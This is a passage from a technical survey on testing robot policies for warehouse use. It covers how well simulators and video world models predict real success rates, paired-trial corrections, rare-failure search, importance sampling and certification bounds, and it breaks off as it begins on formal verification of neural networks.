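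| | Appearance | Layout | Wording of instructions | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would work on layout changes even though unfamiliar objects are the bigger problem. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five models matched the real ranking exactly when the instructions changed, but had no correlation with it when the appearance changed. So validating a simulator for one kind of change does not validate it for another. The real ranking is also uncertain, because it is based on about 45 trials per model for each kind of change. Near a 50% success rate, that gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

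Fine-tuning the policies on a little data from REALM raised its average rank correlation with the real arm from 0.70 to 0.875. This may help developers, but it is unsuitable for acceptance testing because the fine-tuned policy is not the one the robot will run. *SimFoundry* (2026) avoids the problem by testing unmodified policies in its simulated scenes, and reports an average correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. In its own comparison, the correlation was more than 0.59 higher than that of PolaRiS, another simulator, which does better when developers fine-tune the policies for it.

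### Why a high correlation does not validate a collision rate

A high correlation between simulated and real average success rates across policies is almost no evidence that the simulator reproduces rare events. Suppose six policies succeed in 20% to 90% of real trials, and each hits a person in one trial in 10,000. A simulator that reproduced everything except these collisions would get each success rate wrong by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the correlation would still be almost exactly 1.

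Paired trials would probably not reveal the error either. With 90 real trials per policy, or 540 in total, the expected number of collisions is 0.05. If none occurred, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate would still be about 0.6%.

Collisions also have different causes from most task failures. An arm's success depends on how the gripper holds a carton, while a robot's collision with a worker may depend on tyre grip, braking delay and where the worker is looking. A tester who simulates collisions has to check the simulator's models of these factors separately against physical tests. Even then, a search in simulation can only find failures the simulator can produce.

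### Correcting simulation with a few real trials

Simulators often rank policies well but get the success rates wrong. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes in simulation, ranked three policies correctly on both of its tasks, but most of the simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. The learned simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) made the scores slightly too high. Because the error can go in either direction, a buyer can't correct for it by subtracting a standard margin.

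Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the error from paired trials and correct for it. Let Y be the real result of a trial and f the simulated result of the same trial, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Since Y = f + (Y − f), the same is true of the averages:

average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

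The tester can estimate the average of f from thousands of simulated trials, and needs real trials only for the difference:

estimated real success = simulated mean + mean paired difference

If the simulated mean is 0.90 and the mean difference is −0.06, the estimate is 0.84. This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is inaccurate, but a poor simulator makes it more uncertain.

With N simulated trials and n pairs, the variance of the estimate is roughly

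variance of f ÷ N + variance of (Y − f) ÷ n

Running more simulations shrinks only the first term. Once N is very large, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.96 × √(variance of (Y − f) ÷ n), so halving it takes four times as many pairs.

Suppose that in 100 pairs, the simulated arm succeeds 10 times when the real one fails, and the reverse happens 4 times. The mean difference is −0.06, and its variance is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136. With a better simulator, these counts might be 7 and 1. The mean difference would still be −0.06, but the variance would be only 0.076. These are the resulting margins, in percentage points either way:

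| Real trials or pairs | Real trials alone | Simulator that disagrees in 14% of pairs | Simulator that disagrees in 8% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| 400 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The simulator that disagrees in 14% of pairs does not reduce the number of real trials needed, even with unlimited simulation, whereas the one that disagrees in 8% reduces it by about 43%.

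A tester can get more out of a mediocre simulator by giving it a weight w:

estimate = real mean + w × (mean of all simulated trials − mean of the paired simulated trials)

With w = 1, this is the same estimate as before when there are many more simulations than pairs. If ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results within the pairs, the best weight is ρ times the standard deviation of Y divided by that of f. With unlimited simulation, the variance is then

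(1 − ρ²) × variance of Y ÷ n

A correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance, so 75 pairs are as informative as 100 real trials alone. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81%, and one near zero removes almost none. The simulator that disagrees in 14% of pairs has a correlation of 0.40, so the best weight would reduce the number of real trials needed by 16% instead of not at all.

However, the tester has to estimate the weight, and estimating it from a few pairs can make the interval too narrow. Badithela and colleagues tested a method that estimates the weight from the measured correlation, and found that as they added simulated trials, its intervals could fail to contain the true average more often than they should. Their own method keeps the weight at 1 and calculates an interval that is valid for small samples.

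### How many trials the correction saved

Badithela and colleagues tested their method on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, which they copied into a physics simulator from single photographs. They gave partial credit in both real and simulated trials. They ran the arm and the simulator with the same random seed, and averaged each simulated score over slightly different starting positions to reduce noise.

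One experiment tested a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, using 60 real objects, each paired with a simulated version, and 700 additional simulated objects. The correlation between paired real and simulated results was about 0.7, and the 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach that width than real testing alone would have. For π₀, a general-purpose policy fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

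The tomato experiment could ideally have saved nearly half the trials, because the variance of the difference was only about half the variance of the real scores. The actual saving was smaller, probably because the method used an interval that is guaranteed to be valid with small samples.

The saving disappeared when the most difficult starting position for π₀ was excluded. The policy then averaged 0.98 on the real arm and 0.93 in simulation, but the paired correlation was −0.05. The policy rarely failed on the real arm, and the simulator did not predict which trials would fail. This is discouraging for acceptance testing, because a policy ready for acceptance should rarely fail.

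The simulated objects also have to come from the same mix as the real ones. In the experiment with π₀, the additional objects came from another collection. The average simulated score was 0.82 for the paired objects and 0.77 for the additional ones, which shifts the estimate by almost the whole difference. A warehouse tester can avoid this by drawing all products at random from one stock list, then choosing at random which ones to also test on the real arm. The tester should also finish adjusting the simulator before collecting the pairs, because tuning it to match the pairs would hide the error they are meant to measure.

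### Video world models as evaluators

World models are attractive because they don't require anyone to build a 3D model of every product or measure its friction. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They fine-tuned the company's Veo 2 video model on robot recordings to generate four camera views from the current images and the robot's planned poses. The policy receives the generated images and chooses its next movements, and the cycle repeats for 8 seconds. People then judge whether the robot completed the task.

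They compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of one Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, the world model ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. They then edited the scenes to add a coloured cloth, a toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the best version of the policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success most and extra toys least. Across these conditions, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06.

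They also used edited scenes to look for unsafe behaviour. In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. They recreated the scene with props, and the real robot did the same. This is a good way to find hazards without endangering anyone, but a few confirmed examples do not give a rate of unsafe behaviour. Estimating one would also require knowing how many of the predicted hazards were false alarms and how many real ones the video model missed.

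The videos contain errors that matter for handling. In one, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching another. Eight seconds is also short for a warehouse, since a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second covers only 12 metres in that time.

Another weakness is that world models trained on robot recordings tend to generate a success even when the robot's movements should lead to a failure, because most of these recordings show successful work. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, try to fix this with a model called HF-WM. They first trained it on about 45,000 robot recordings and 83,000 recordings of people handling objects. They then altered the movements from successful recordings, for example by making the gripper reopen too soon, and rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered movements and looked physically possible.

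A test of the result compared the robot's movements, estimated from generated videos, with the movements the model had been given. The error rose from 0.445 on successful runs to 0.712 on failed ones for OSCAR, one of the best earlier models, but only from 0.328 to 0.336 for HF-WM.

They also used HF-WM to evaluate six general-purpose policies, each on the same 90 sessions. HF-WM received the first image and the policy's sequence of movements, and generated a video of what would happen next. The language model GPT-5 then judged whether the task had succeeded. The simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and differed from them by 2.4 percentage points on average. The MMRV was only 0.002, and it came entirely from two policies that tied in simulation but differed by one success on the real robot.

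This test was probably easier than the one with Veo because the movements appear to come from recordings of the real sessions. If so, the policy had already reacted to the real scene, and HF-WM only had to predict whether those movements succeeded. The movements may also reveal the result, for instance if an arm tries the same grasp three times. To learn how a policy will behave in an untested aisle, a buyer needs an evaluator that responds to the policy at every step.

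### What six policies can show

With one data point per policy, a correlation of 0.983 across six policies has a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.998 by the usual approximation. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 for its own world model across eight policies, which gives an interval of about 0.94 to 0.998. The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 in *DREAM* are based on three policies each. The approximation gives no interval for three points because its formula divides by √(n − 3). Random guessing would put three policies in the right order one time in six.

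*RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulation with a real robot on one task, using three policies. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but it can't show whether the simulator would distinguish between two good policies.

More trials give a more precise estimate of each policy's success rate, and the correlation in *RoboWorld* improved as trials were added. But more trials don't increase the number of policies tested, and a buyer's policy may fail in a way that none of the tested ones did. *RoboWorld*, Tu and colleagues and *MolmoSpaces* (2026) all take real-world results from RoboArena, a shared programme of robot trials, so their high correlations aren't fully independent evidence.

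### Evidence for mobile robots

Most of these comparisons involve arms at a table, but a warehouse operator also needs evidence of how robots drive among people. *MolmoSpaces* provides simulated scenes for both navigation and manipulation, but it reports correlations with real robots only for picking, opening and closing. The correlation is 0.96 for picking and less certain for the other two, which have fewer real trials. Choromanski and colleagues note that simulation has proved substantially predictive for self-driving cars, while its use for evaluating learned manipulation is still new. The results for cars give little support to a warehouse simulator, because they do not show whether simulated workers step out from between racks as real ones do.

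In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of camera-based policy on simulated and on real data, then tested both versions on a wheeled robot. The simulator-trained version's success rate was 31 percentage points higher. They attribute this to an image network pretrained on varied images and to practice in simulation, which lets a policy learn from the situations its own actions lead to.

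This result shows that a policy can learn to navigate in simulation, but not that its simulated score predicts its real-world score. The two scores were far apart for one of the policies that Abi Hana and colleagues tested on the blocked route. Validating simulated scores requires testing several navigation policies both in simulation and in the real world.

Khor and Weng argue that average simulated reward is an unreliable guide to which walking policy will work best on a real legged robot. They suggest ranking policies by their worst average score over mixes of situations close to the simulated mix, and report that this predicts real performance better. But their proof that the new ranking is never less reliable has a gap, because it assumes that giving bad outcomes more weight makes the scores less variable. If a policy succeeds 99% of the time, giving failures enough weight to lower the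 success rate to 90% raises the variance from about 0.01 to 0.09.

For the invented warehouse, the buyer should therefore ask the tester to run encounters on the actual floor, such as trials with a dummy at a blind corner, and repeat them in simulation. Comparing speeds and distances can reveal an error in the simulator long before a difference in collision rates is measurable. Suppose the robot reaches the corner at 1.4 metres per second in simulation but at 1.7 in reality. On a dry floor, it needs 0.93 metres to stop from the simulated speed and 1.30 metres from the real one. With a person 1 metre ahead, the simulated robot would stop safely, but the real one would hit the person. Trials with a dummy don't measure how often workers give way, so the tester also needs recordings of real workers to set the behaviour of the simulated ones.

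## Finding rare failures and estimating their rate

Testing for rare failures involves both finding conditions in which the policy fails and estimating how often it will fail in service, two tasks that are easy to confuse. Suppose a supplier runs a search program against the policy in the invented warehouse and gets 1,000 simulated collisions in 5,000 runs. This doesn't mean that 20% of encounters in service will end in a collision, because the program picked conditions that were likely to cause one. All 1,000 could be small variations on a picker who kneels in the glare of a dock door, and the count doesn't depend on whether that happens once a year or a hundred times a day.

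Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning as ways to find failures, and importance sampling as a way to estimate their probability. All of these methods need many runs, so testers mostly use them in simulation, where they can find only the failures that the simulator reproduces.

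### Falsification with a scored rule

Falsification is a search for any run that breaks a stated rule. Almost every run passes, so pass or fail results do little to guide the search. The tester therefore scores each run by how close it came to breaking the rule.

Take the rule that a robot must not move faster than 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre of a person. With d as the distance in metres and v as the speed, the score at each moment is the larger of d − 1 and 0.5 − v, and the score of the whole run is its lowest value. A negative score means that the robot broke the rule. A robot that passes a person at 1.5 metres per second scores 0.3 if it stays 1.3 metres away and 0.1 if it comes within 1.1 metres. Both runs pass, but the program now knows which one to build on:

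1. It runs a batch of scenarios with random values for the light, the person's walking speed and the moment they set off.
2. It keeps the scenarios with the lowest scores.
3. It changes their values slightly and runs them again.
4. It repeats this until a score turns negative or the budget runs out.

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists more sophisticated ways to choose the next scenario, including genetic algorithms, tree search and models that predict the score without a full simulation. The result of any of these methods depends on the score. The score here compares metres with metres per second, and scaling them differently could lead the program to different failures. If the search finds nothing, failures may still exist in places it didn't look.

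### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification can return absurd scenarios, such as a picker who sprints backwards in the dark. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure instead. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is a failure

Each s is a state of the simulation, and each a is a disturbance, such as a person's next step or an error in a sensor reading. P is the probability of the whole sequence. Reinforcement learning can solve this by choosing one disturbance at a time, with a reward for likely choices and a penalty if the run ends without a failure.

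*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing, a situation closer to that of a robot working among pickers. The 2018 article also describes a version that looks for failures in one system that don't occur in another, which would suit a buyer who wants to know what an update has made worse.

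The failure rate is the total probability of all failure sequences, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely one. If the most likely sequence has a probability of one in a million, and 1,000 others have a probability of one in ten million each, the total is about one in 10,000. Which sequence is most likely depends on the assumed probabilities, which come from experts or field data.

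Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same type of failure repeatedly and to find failures that the vehicle could not have avoided. They reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the search.

### Which failures the policy could have avoided

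Fuzzing, which means running a program on many partly random inputs to make it fail, has the same problem with unavoidable failures. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, address it in three steps. First, they run the policy from a random starting state and, wherever an action could have several outcomes, favour the ones that seem closest to an unsafe state. If the run reaches an unsafe state, they then check whether different decisions could have guaranteed safety from any of the earlier states, which would make the failure avoidable. Finally, they look for the fault, which they define as the decision that took the robot from a state where safety was still possible to one where it was not.

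This is useful for a blind corner, where a robot travelling at 2.0 metres per second can't stop in time for a picker who steps out 1 metre ahead. The fault occurs earlier, when the policy does not slow down as it approaches the corner. A supplier who looked only at the last second might try to make the policy brake sooner after the picker appears, which would not help.

In experiments by Jain and colleagues, biased sampling found many more unsafe runs than uniform sampling, and checking whether a state was safe was often quick. But their planning problems came with a list of possible outcomes for each action, which a camera-driven policy lacks. Their definition of safety also rules out any possible harmful outcome, however unlikely. If the model lets a person step out anywhere at any time, a moving robot is almost never safe, and the method would classify nearly every collision as unavoidable.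 The tester therefore has to limit what simulated people can do, and should tell the buyer those limits.

### Sampling near the boundary

Some searches map the conditions under which success turns into failure, instead of looking for individual failures. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) does this for simulated robot arms performing pick-and-place tasks. The idea is that a run provides little information under conditions where the arm nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

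In the first stage, Kim ran 10,000 trials with each of two arms, spread evenly over conditions such as the object's weight and the accuracy of the joints. The Franka Panda with a two-finger gripper succeeded in 33.3% of trials, and the UR5e with a suction gripper in 74.3%. Kim then divided the range of each continuous condition into ten bins and kept the part of the range where the Franka succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. In the second stage, Kim ran 10,000 more Franka trials within those narrower ranges, and 63.9% succeeded.

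A statistical model then predicted failure from the conditions. Its AUC is the chance that it rates a random failed trial as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.754 with the first stage alone and 0.780 with both. Kim attributes the improvement to the focus on the boundary, but the second model also had twice as many Franka trials. In a comparison meant to give every strategy 20,000 trials, uniform sampling has the same 0.754 as the first stage alone, so it is unclear whether the larger uniform test was run. Only 31.1% of the second-stage trials landed in the boundary zone, although Kim expected about 40% from uniform sampling within the narrowed ranges. One probable reason is that the bins treat each condition separately, while the boundary depends on combinations of conditions.

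Kim also gives a formula for the friction needed for 50% success with an object of m kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) ÷ (3.691 − 1.400m)

For a 1-kilogram object this gives 0.82, but Kim's text gives 0.62. At 0.62, the same model predicts success in about 39% of trials. Kim's deployment advice includes keeping friction above 0.49, a level at which roughly half the picks fail.

That limit is far looser than *ROBOGATE*'s pass mark. To pass, a policy needs at least 92% grasp success, no collisions and at most 3% drops, and must also meet limits on cycle time and missed grasps. Kim says these thresholds derive from industrial safety standards but gives no clause or derivation. A safety standard is an unlikely source for a grasp success rate, which mostly measures productivity. The collision threshold is also weaker than it looks, because the test suite has only 68 scenarios, and no collisions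 in 68 independent trials would still be compatible with a collision rate of up to 4.3% at 95% confidence. A buyer should treat the thresholds as Kim's proposals and set their own.

The boundary map describes a scripted controller, not a learned policy. Kim tested seven vision-language-action models separately, and all seven failed in all 68 scenarios, while the scripted controller succeeded in every one. One of the models, a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of trials on a LIBERO task suite. Kim attributes the drop to differences between the two simulators, but the objects, layouts and cameras differed too. A fault in how the test feeds images to the models or converts their outputs into movements could also explain why they failed even in the easiest scenes. The scripted controller's success doesn't rule that out, and Kim suspects that the movements were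 scaled wrongly for one of the models. The fine-tuned GR00T model still received a "confidence score" of 49 out of 100, because it was quick and had no collisions.

The Franka's 33.3% is an average over evenly spread conditions. A real warehouse might handle mostly light cartons with good grip, so none of these percentages can be taken as its failure rate.

### Importance sampling

Suppose that in the invented warehouse, the robot passes within 10 centimetres of a person at more than 0.5 metres per second in one encounter in 10,000. That is 240 such close passes a year. The obvious way to estimate the rate is to simulate encounters in the proportions expected in service and count. Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025), in *Gradient-Free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation*, give the relative error of this plain sampling, which is the standard error divided by the rate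 itself:

relative error = √((1 − r) ÷ (N × r))

Here r is the failure rate and N is the number of trials. For r = 0.0001 and a relative error of 10%, N is about one million. Most of those trials are uneventful and add almost no information.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for it. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in service, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

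r = Σ p(x) × f(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

r = Σ q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × f(x)

The failure rate is the average of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × f(x) over scenarios drawn from the test mix q, called the proposal. To estimate it, the tester draws scenarios from q, gives each failure the weight w = p(x) ÷ q(x), adds up the weights and divides by the number of trials. The method still works if outcomes also vary by chance, with f(x) as the probability of failure in scenario x.

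Suppose all the close passes involve people kneeling in an aisle, who make up 0.1% of encounters, and the policy passes 10% of them too closely. The true failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. If the tester makes kneeling people half of all trials, about 5% of trials fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Because every failure has the same weight, the relative error after N trials is √(0.95 ÷ (0.05 × N)). Reducing it to 10% takes 1,900 trials, compared with about a million if encounters are sampled at their natural frequency.

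The ideal proposal would contain only failures, each in proportion to its probability in service, and would give the failure rate with no random error. But constructing it requires already knowing the failure rate, as Eshra and Papakonstantinou note. In practice, testers use what a search has found to build an approximate proposal, then estimate the rate with that.

### When the estimate is half the truth

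In the NASA presentation *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn that probabilities from accelerated testing may be misleading. In the invented warehouse, suppose that kneeling people account for only half of the close passes, because the policy passes 5% of them too closely. The other half involve people carrying long boxes, who make up 0.5% of encounters. If the search never found this problem and the proposal leaves these people out, the estimate will miss half of the close passes.

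About 48 of 1,900 trials fail, all with kneeling people. The estimated failure rate is 0.00005, half the true rate of 0.0001, with a relative standard error of about 14%. The 95% interval, roughly 0.000036 to 0.000064, excludes the true rate. Ten times as many trials would narrow the interval, but the estimate would stay near 0.00005. The standard error measures only how much results vary among the scenarios the proposal includes, so it cannot show that a group is missing.

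The method requires q to be above zero wherever a failure can occur in service. A common way to ensure this is a defensive mixture, which draws a share α of the trials from the biased mix and the rest from the service mix. The test probability of any scenario is then at least (1 − α) × p, so no weight can exceed 1 ÷ (1 − α), which is 2 when α = 0.5.

This makes the estimate correct on average, but it may not help in a given test. Of 1,900 trials, 950 now come from the service mix, and these are expected to include 0.0475 close passes with box carriers. About 95% of such tests would include none and would still give an estimate of roughly half the true rate. In most of the others, a single failure with a weight of 2 would raise the estimate to about 0.0011, eleven times the true rate. A tester who got that result might well dismiss it as an outlier.

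### Certifying a bound

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the limit on the weights to calculate an upper bound that accounts for this problem. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure rate is no higher than

Z + √(2V × ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7 × ln(2/β) × W ÷ (3(N − 1))

Z is the weighted estimate, V is the measured variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. The last term covers heavily weighted failures that the test may have missed by chance. With 1,900 trials, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, this term is 0.0091, about 90 times the true rate in the example, so the bound is valid but too loose to use. Reducing that term alone to 0.0001 would take about 172,000 trials, whereas plain sampling could support a bound of 0.0001 with about 30,000 trials if none failed. Much of the large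 saving from importance sampling can therefore disappear when the tester wants a guarantee that holds even if the proposal is poor.

The "viable initial sets" in the paper's title are sets of starting conditions from which a machine should be able to obey a rule. DNV, a certification company that employs one of the researchers, summarises the method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* as finding the likely failure region, targeting it in testing, and then certifying the resulting probability.

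In one experiment, a car had to brake without hitting the car ahead. Dietrich and colleagues calculated which starting distances and speeds were safe if the car braked at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated braking at only 3. About 0.845% of the starts calculated to be safe ended in a collision, and almost all of these were close to the edge of the safe set. The weighted bound approached that rate faster than an ordinary binomial bound did.

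The other experiment involved a simulated drone that had to reach a height of 0.92 metres within a second and stay between that height and 1.5 metres. The region the search identified missed some failures. With a million simulated flights, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound 0.0143, compared with a true rate of about 0.0137. The missed failures had little effect on the weighted bound because 85% of the flights came from the ordinary mix, where failures were common enough to appear thousands of times. This is encouraging for failure rates near 1%, but it doesn't show that the method works as well at one in 10,000.

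### Splitting

Splitting, or subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. For close passes in the invented warehouse, the steps could be coming within 1 metre of a person at speed, then 60, 30 and 10 centimetres. The tester simulates 1,000 ordinary encounters, keeps those that reach the first step, and generates 1,000 new encounters from them, either by restarting the simulation from the moment they reached it with new random events or by slightly changing the original conditions. The tester keeps the new encounters that reach the second step and repeats the process for the remaining steps. If a tenth of the encounters simulated for each of the four steps reach it, the estimated rate is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 per encounter.

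This takes 4,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 19%, and plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs to match that. The real error is larger because runs copied from the same few encounters resemble one another. Eshra and Papakonstantinou say it is difficult and computationally demanding to choose steps that are close enough together and to sample each one well.

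Splitting also relies on failures developing gradually. A policy that never detects people carrying long boxes may pass them at a normal distance until one of them turns, and then hit the box without any warning in the score. Splitting may discard such encounters at an early step, and the final estimate would then omit them, as the poor proposal did.

### A walking robot and a model of its risks

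In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (July 2026), He, Tian and colleagues used importance sampling to test a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot. They trained a small network, the criticality model, to predict how likely the robot was to fail, given its state and the ground ahead. Failures included falling, hitting the ground hard with the body or thigh, getting stuck and running out of time. During each test run, they used the model's predictions to select dangerous bumps and dips more often from a grid of 10,000.

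The original policy failed in an estimated 0.0358% of runs, or about one in 2,800, based on 119,990 weighted runs. The same number of plain runs would have contained about 43 failures. The weighted test contained at least 681, the number that changed from failure to success when He and colleagues repeated the runs with an improved system. Because the failures have unequal weights, having sixteen times as many does not make the estimate sixteen times as informative. He and colleagues caution that the gain in precision has to be measured from the actual weights and outcomes.

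A defensive mixture at each step does little to limit the weight of a whole run, because the robot meets new ground at every step and the run's weight is the product of its step weights. Drawing 1% of the bumps uniformly limits each step's weight to about 100, but two such steps could give a weight of 10,000, and a test run can have 30 steps.

The improved system combined the original policy with a specialist trained on dangerous ground, and it failed in 0.0147% of runs. The criticality model determined the specialist's training data, when the specialist took over, and the test conditions. Using one model saves work, but an error in it could affect all three. If the model wrongly rates a certain kind of dip as harmless, the specialist will rarely train on it, take over there, or be tested on it. An independent tester should build a separate proposal.

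They also tested a real arm that placed a banana on a plate, in 50 weighted trials per policy. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 11.2%, with a 95% interval of 6.2% to 16.7%. The effective number of trials, a rough measure of how evenly the weights are spread, was only 12.4. If the test used the same 10% uniform share as the training data collection, a single trial could have a weight of 10, and one more failure with that weight would have added 20 percentage points to the estimate. The interval can't account for that possibility unless the data included such a failure.

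### Would another laboratory get the same answer?

Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, repeated a published importance-sampling test of driving software 100 times on the same simulated car and got 100 different risk estimates. Some difference is inevitable, since two random samples rarely give exactly the same average. The variation in the number of runs is more troubling, because it means a supplier could pay far more to test a safer product. The largest test of that car took nearly 90,000 runs, while the largest test of two generally worse cars took only about 4,000, and nobody could have predicted this.

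Part of the problem is the usual stopping rule, which ends the test once the confidence interval is narrow relative to the estimate. If the test hasn't yet produced a rare failure with a large weight, the results look consistent, which makes the interval narrow, so the test may stop while the estimate is too low.

Capito and colleagues call a test repeatable if two attempts report the same result with a stated probability. They call it reliable if it is also certain to finish within a fixed number of runs for every product in a stated group. Rounding results to a grid can make them match. For example, if two laboratories estimate 0.000097 and 0.000104, both report 0.0001 after rounding to the nearest 0.00005. Shifting the grid by a shared random amount prevents a supplier's true rate from always falling on a rounding boundary.

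Rounding alone is impractical for rare failures. By a formula that Capito and colleagues adapt from earlier work, two laboratories would each need about 17 trillion runs to agree 90% of the time while keeping the error within 0.00001 with 99% probability. Their own algorithm combines rounding with importance sampling, which uses the proposal, and they demonstrate it on a simulated pendulum and a simulated two-legged robot. Laboratories using this algorithm can still agree on a wrong answer. If both use the proposal without the box carriers, they will agree on an estimate that is half the true rate.

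### Every rate depends on assumed frequencies

Every weight includes the probability p(x), which testers have to supply. He et al. made all 10,000 kinds of ground equally likely, so their 0.0358% failure rate applies to that grid, not to any real floor. Testers of warehouse robots have to estimate how often people kneel, carry boxes or step out from behind racks.

Suppose the tester assumes that kneeling people make up 0.1% of encounters in the invented warehouse, but the true share is 1% or 0.01%. The policy still passes 5% of kneeling people too closely, and people with long boxes still account for 120 close passes a year.

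| True share of kneeling people | Close passes a year, kneeling | Close passes a year, long boxes | Total | Rate per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 12 | 120 | 132 | 0.55 |
| 0.1%, as assumed | 120 | 120 | 240 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 120 | 1,320 | 5.5 |

If kneeling is ten times as common as assumed, the total is 5.5 times as high, although the policy hasn't changed. In general, if a type of encounter contributes a share s of the estimated rate and is ten times as common as assumed, the true rate is about 1 + 9s times the estimate. For a type that contributes 2%, the true rate is only 1.18 times the estimate. The tester should therefore spend most effort on measuring the frequencies of the types that contribute most to the rate. Running more simulations to reduce a 10% sampling error to 5% does little good while one of those frequencies could be wrong by a factor of ten.

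Such errors are easy to make. If 2 of 2,000 logged encounters involve kneeling people, the estimated share is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.36%. A log of 20,000 encounters with 20 such cases would narrow the interval to between 0.06% and 0.15%, provided the encounters were independent. Frequencies also change with the work, since pickers may spend all day kneeling at the lower shelves during a stocktake.

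A buyer can correct a frequency without new trials if the supplier has recorded each trial's conditions and result, and how probable those conditions were in service and in the test. The buyer replaces the old service probabilities with those of their own site and recalculates the weights. This works well for kneeling people, who make up half the trials, but badly for types of encounter that the test rarely included, because a few trials would then carry most of the weight.

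Another approach is to calculate the worst rate over all mixes of conditions close to the assumed one, using the optimisation that Khor and Weng developed for choosing walking policies. They measure the distance between two mixes by adding up (new probability)² ÷ (old probability) over all conditions and subtracting 1. Raising kneeling people from 0.1% to 1% of encounters gives a distance of about 0.08. But the worst mix within that distance raises the failure rate almost thirtyfold, because the calculation can put all the extra probability on the failures. For rare failures, giving a plausible range for each important frequency and reporting the rate at both ends is more informative. With kneeling people at 0.01% to 0.36% of encounters, the invented warehouse would have about 130 to 550 close passes a year.

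## Formal verification and runtime protection

A test result describes only the runs that took place. A policy may stop for an obstacle in 300 trials and still fail to stop when the obstacle is somewhere the tester never put it. A proof establishes that the policy's output, or the robot's resulting motion, has a given property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried.

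A proof applies to a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings. The description of the network is nearly exact because a network is itself a formula, but descriptions of brakes, sensors and people are approximations. A proof that uses these approximations holds only where they are accurate enough.

### Verifying the network alone

The simplest proofs cover a single run of the network, without modelling the robot's motion. The tester writes a condition on the inputs and a condition on the output, such as "if an obstacle is ahead within 1.5 metres, the policy does not command forward motion". A program called a verifier then searches for an input that meets the first condition but violates the second. It may find such an input (a counterexample), prove that none exists, or run out of time.

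A verifier can't try every distance between 0 and 1.5 metres, so it calculates bounds. Take a tiny network with one input, the distance d in metres, and one ReLU unit, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

h = max(0, d − 1)

v = 2h − d

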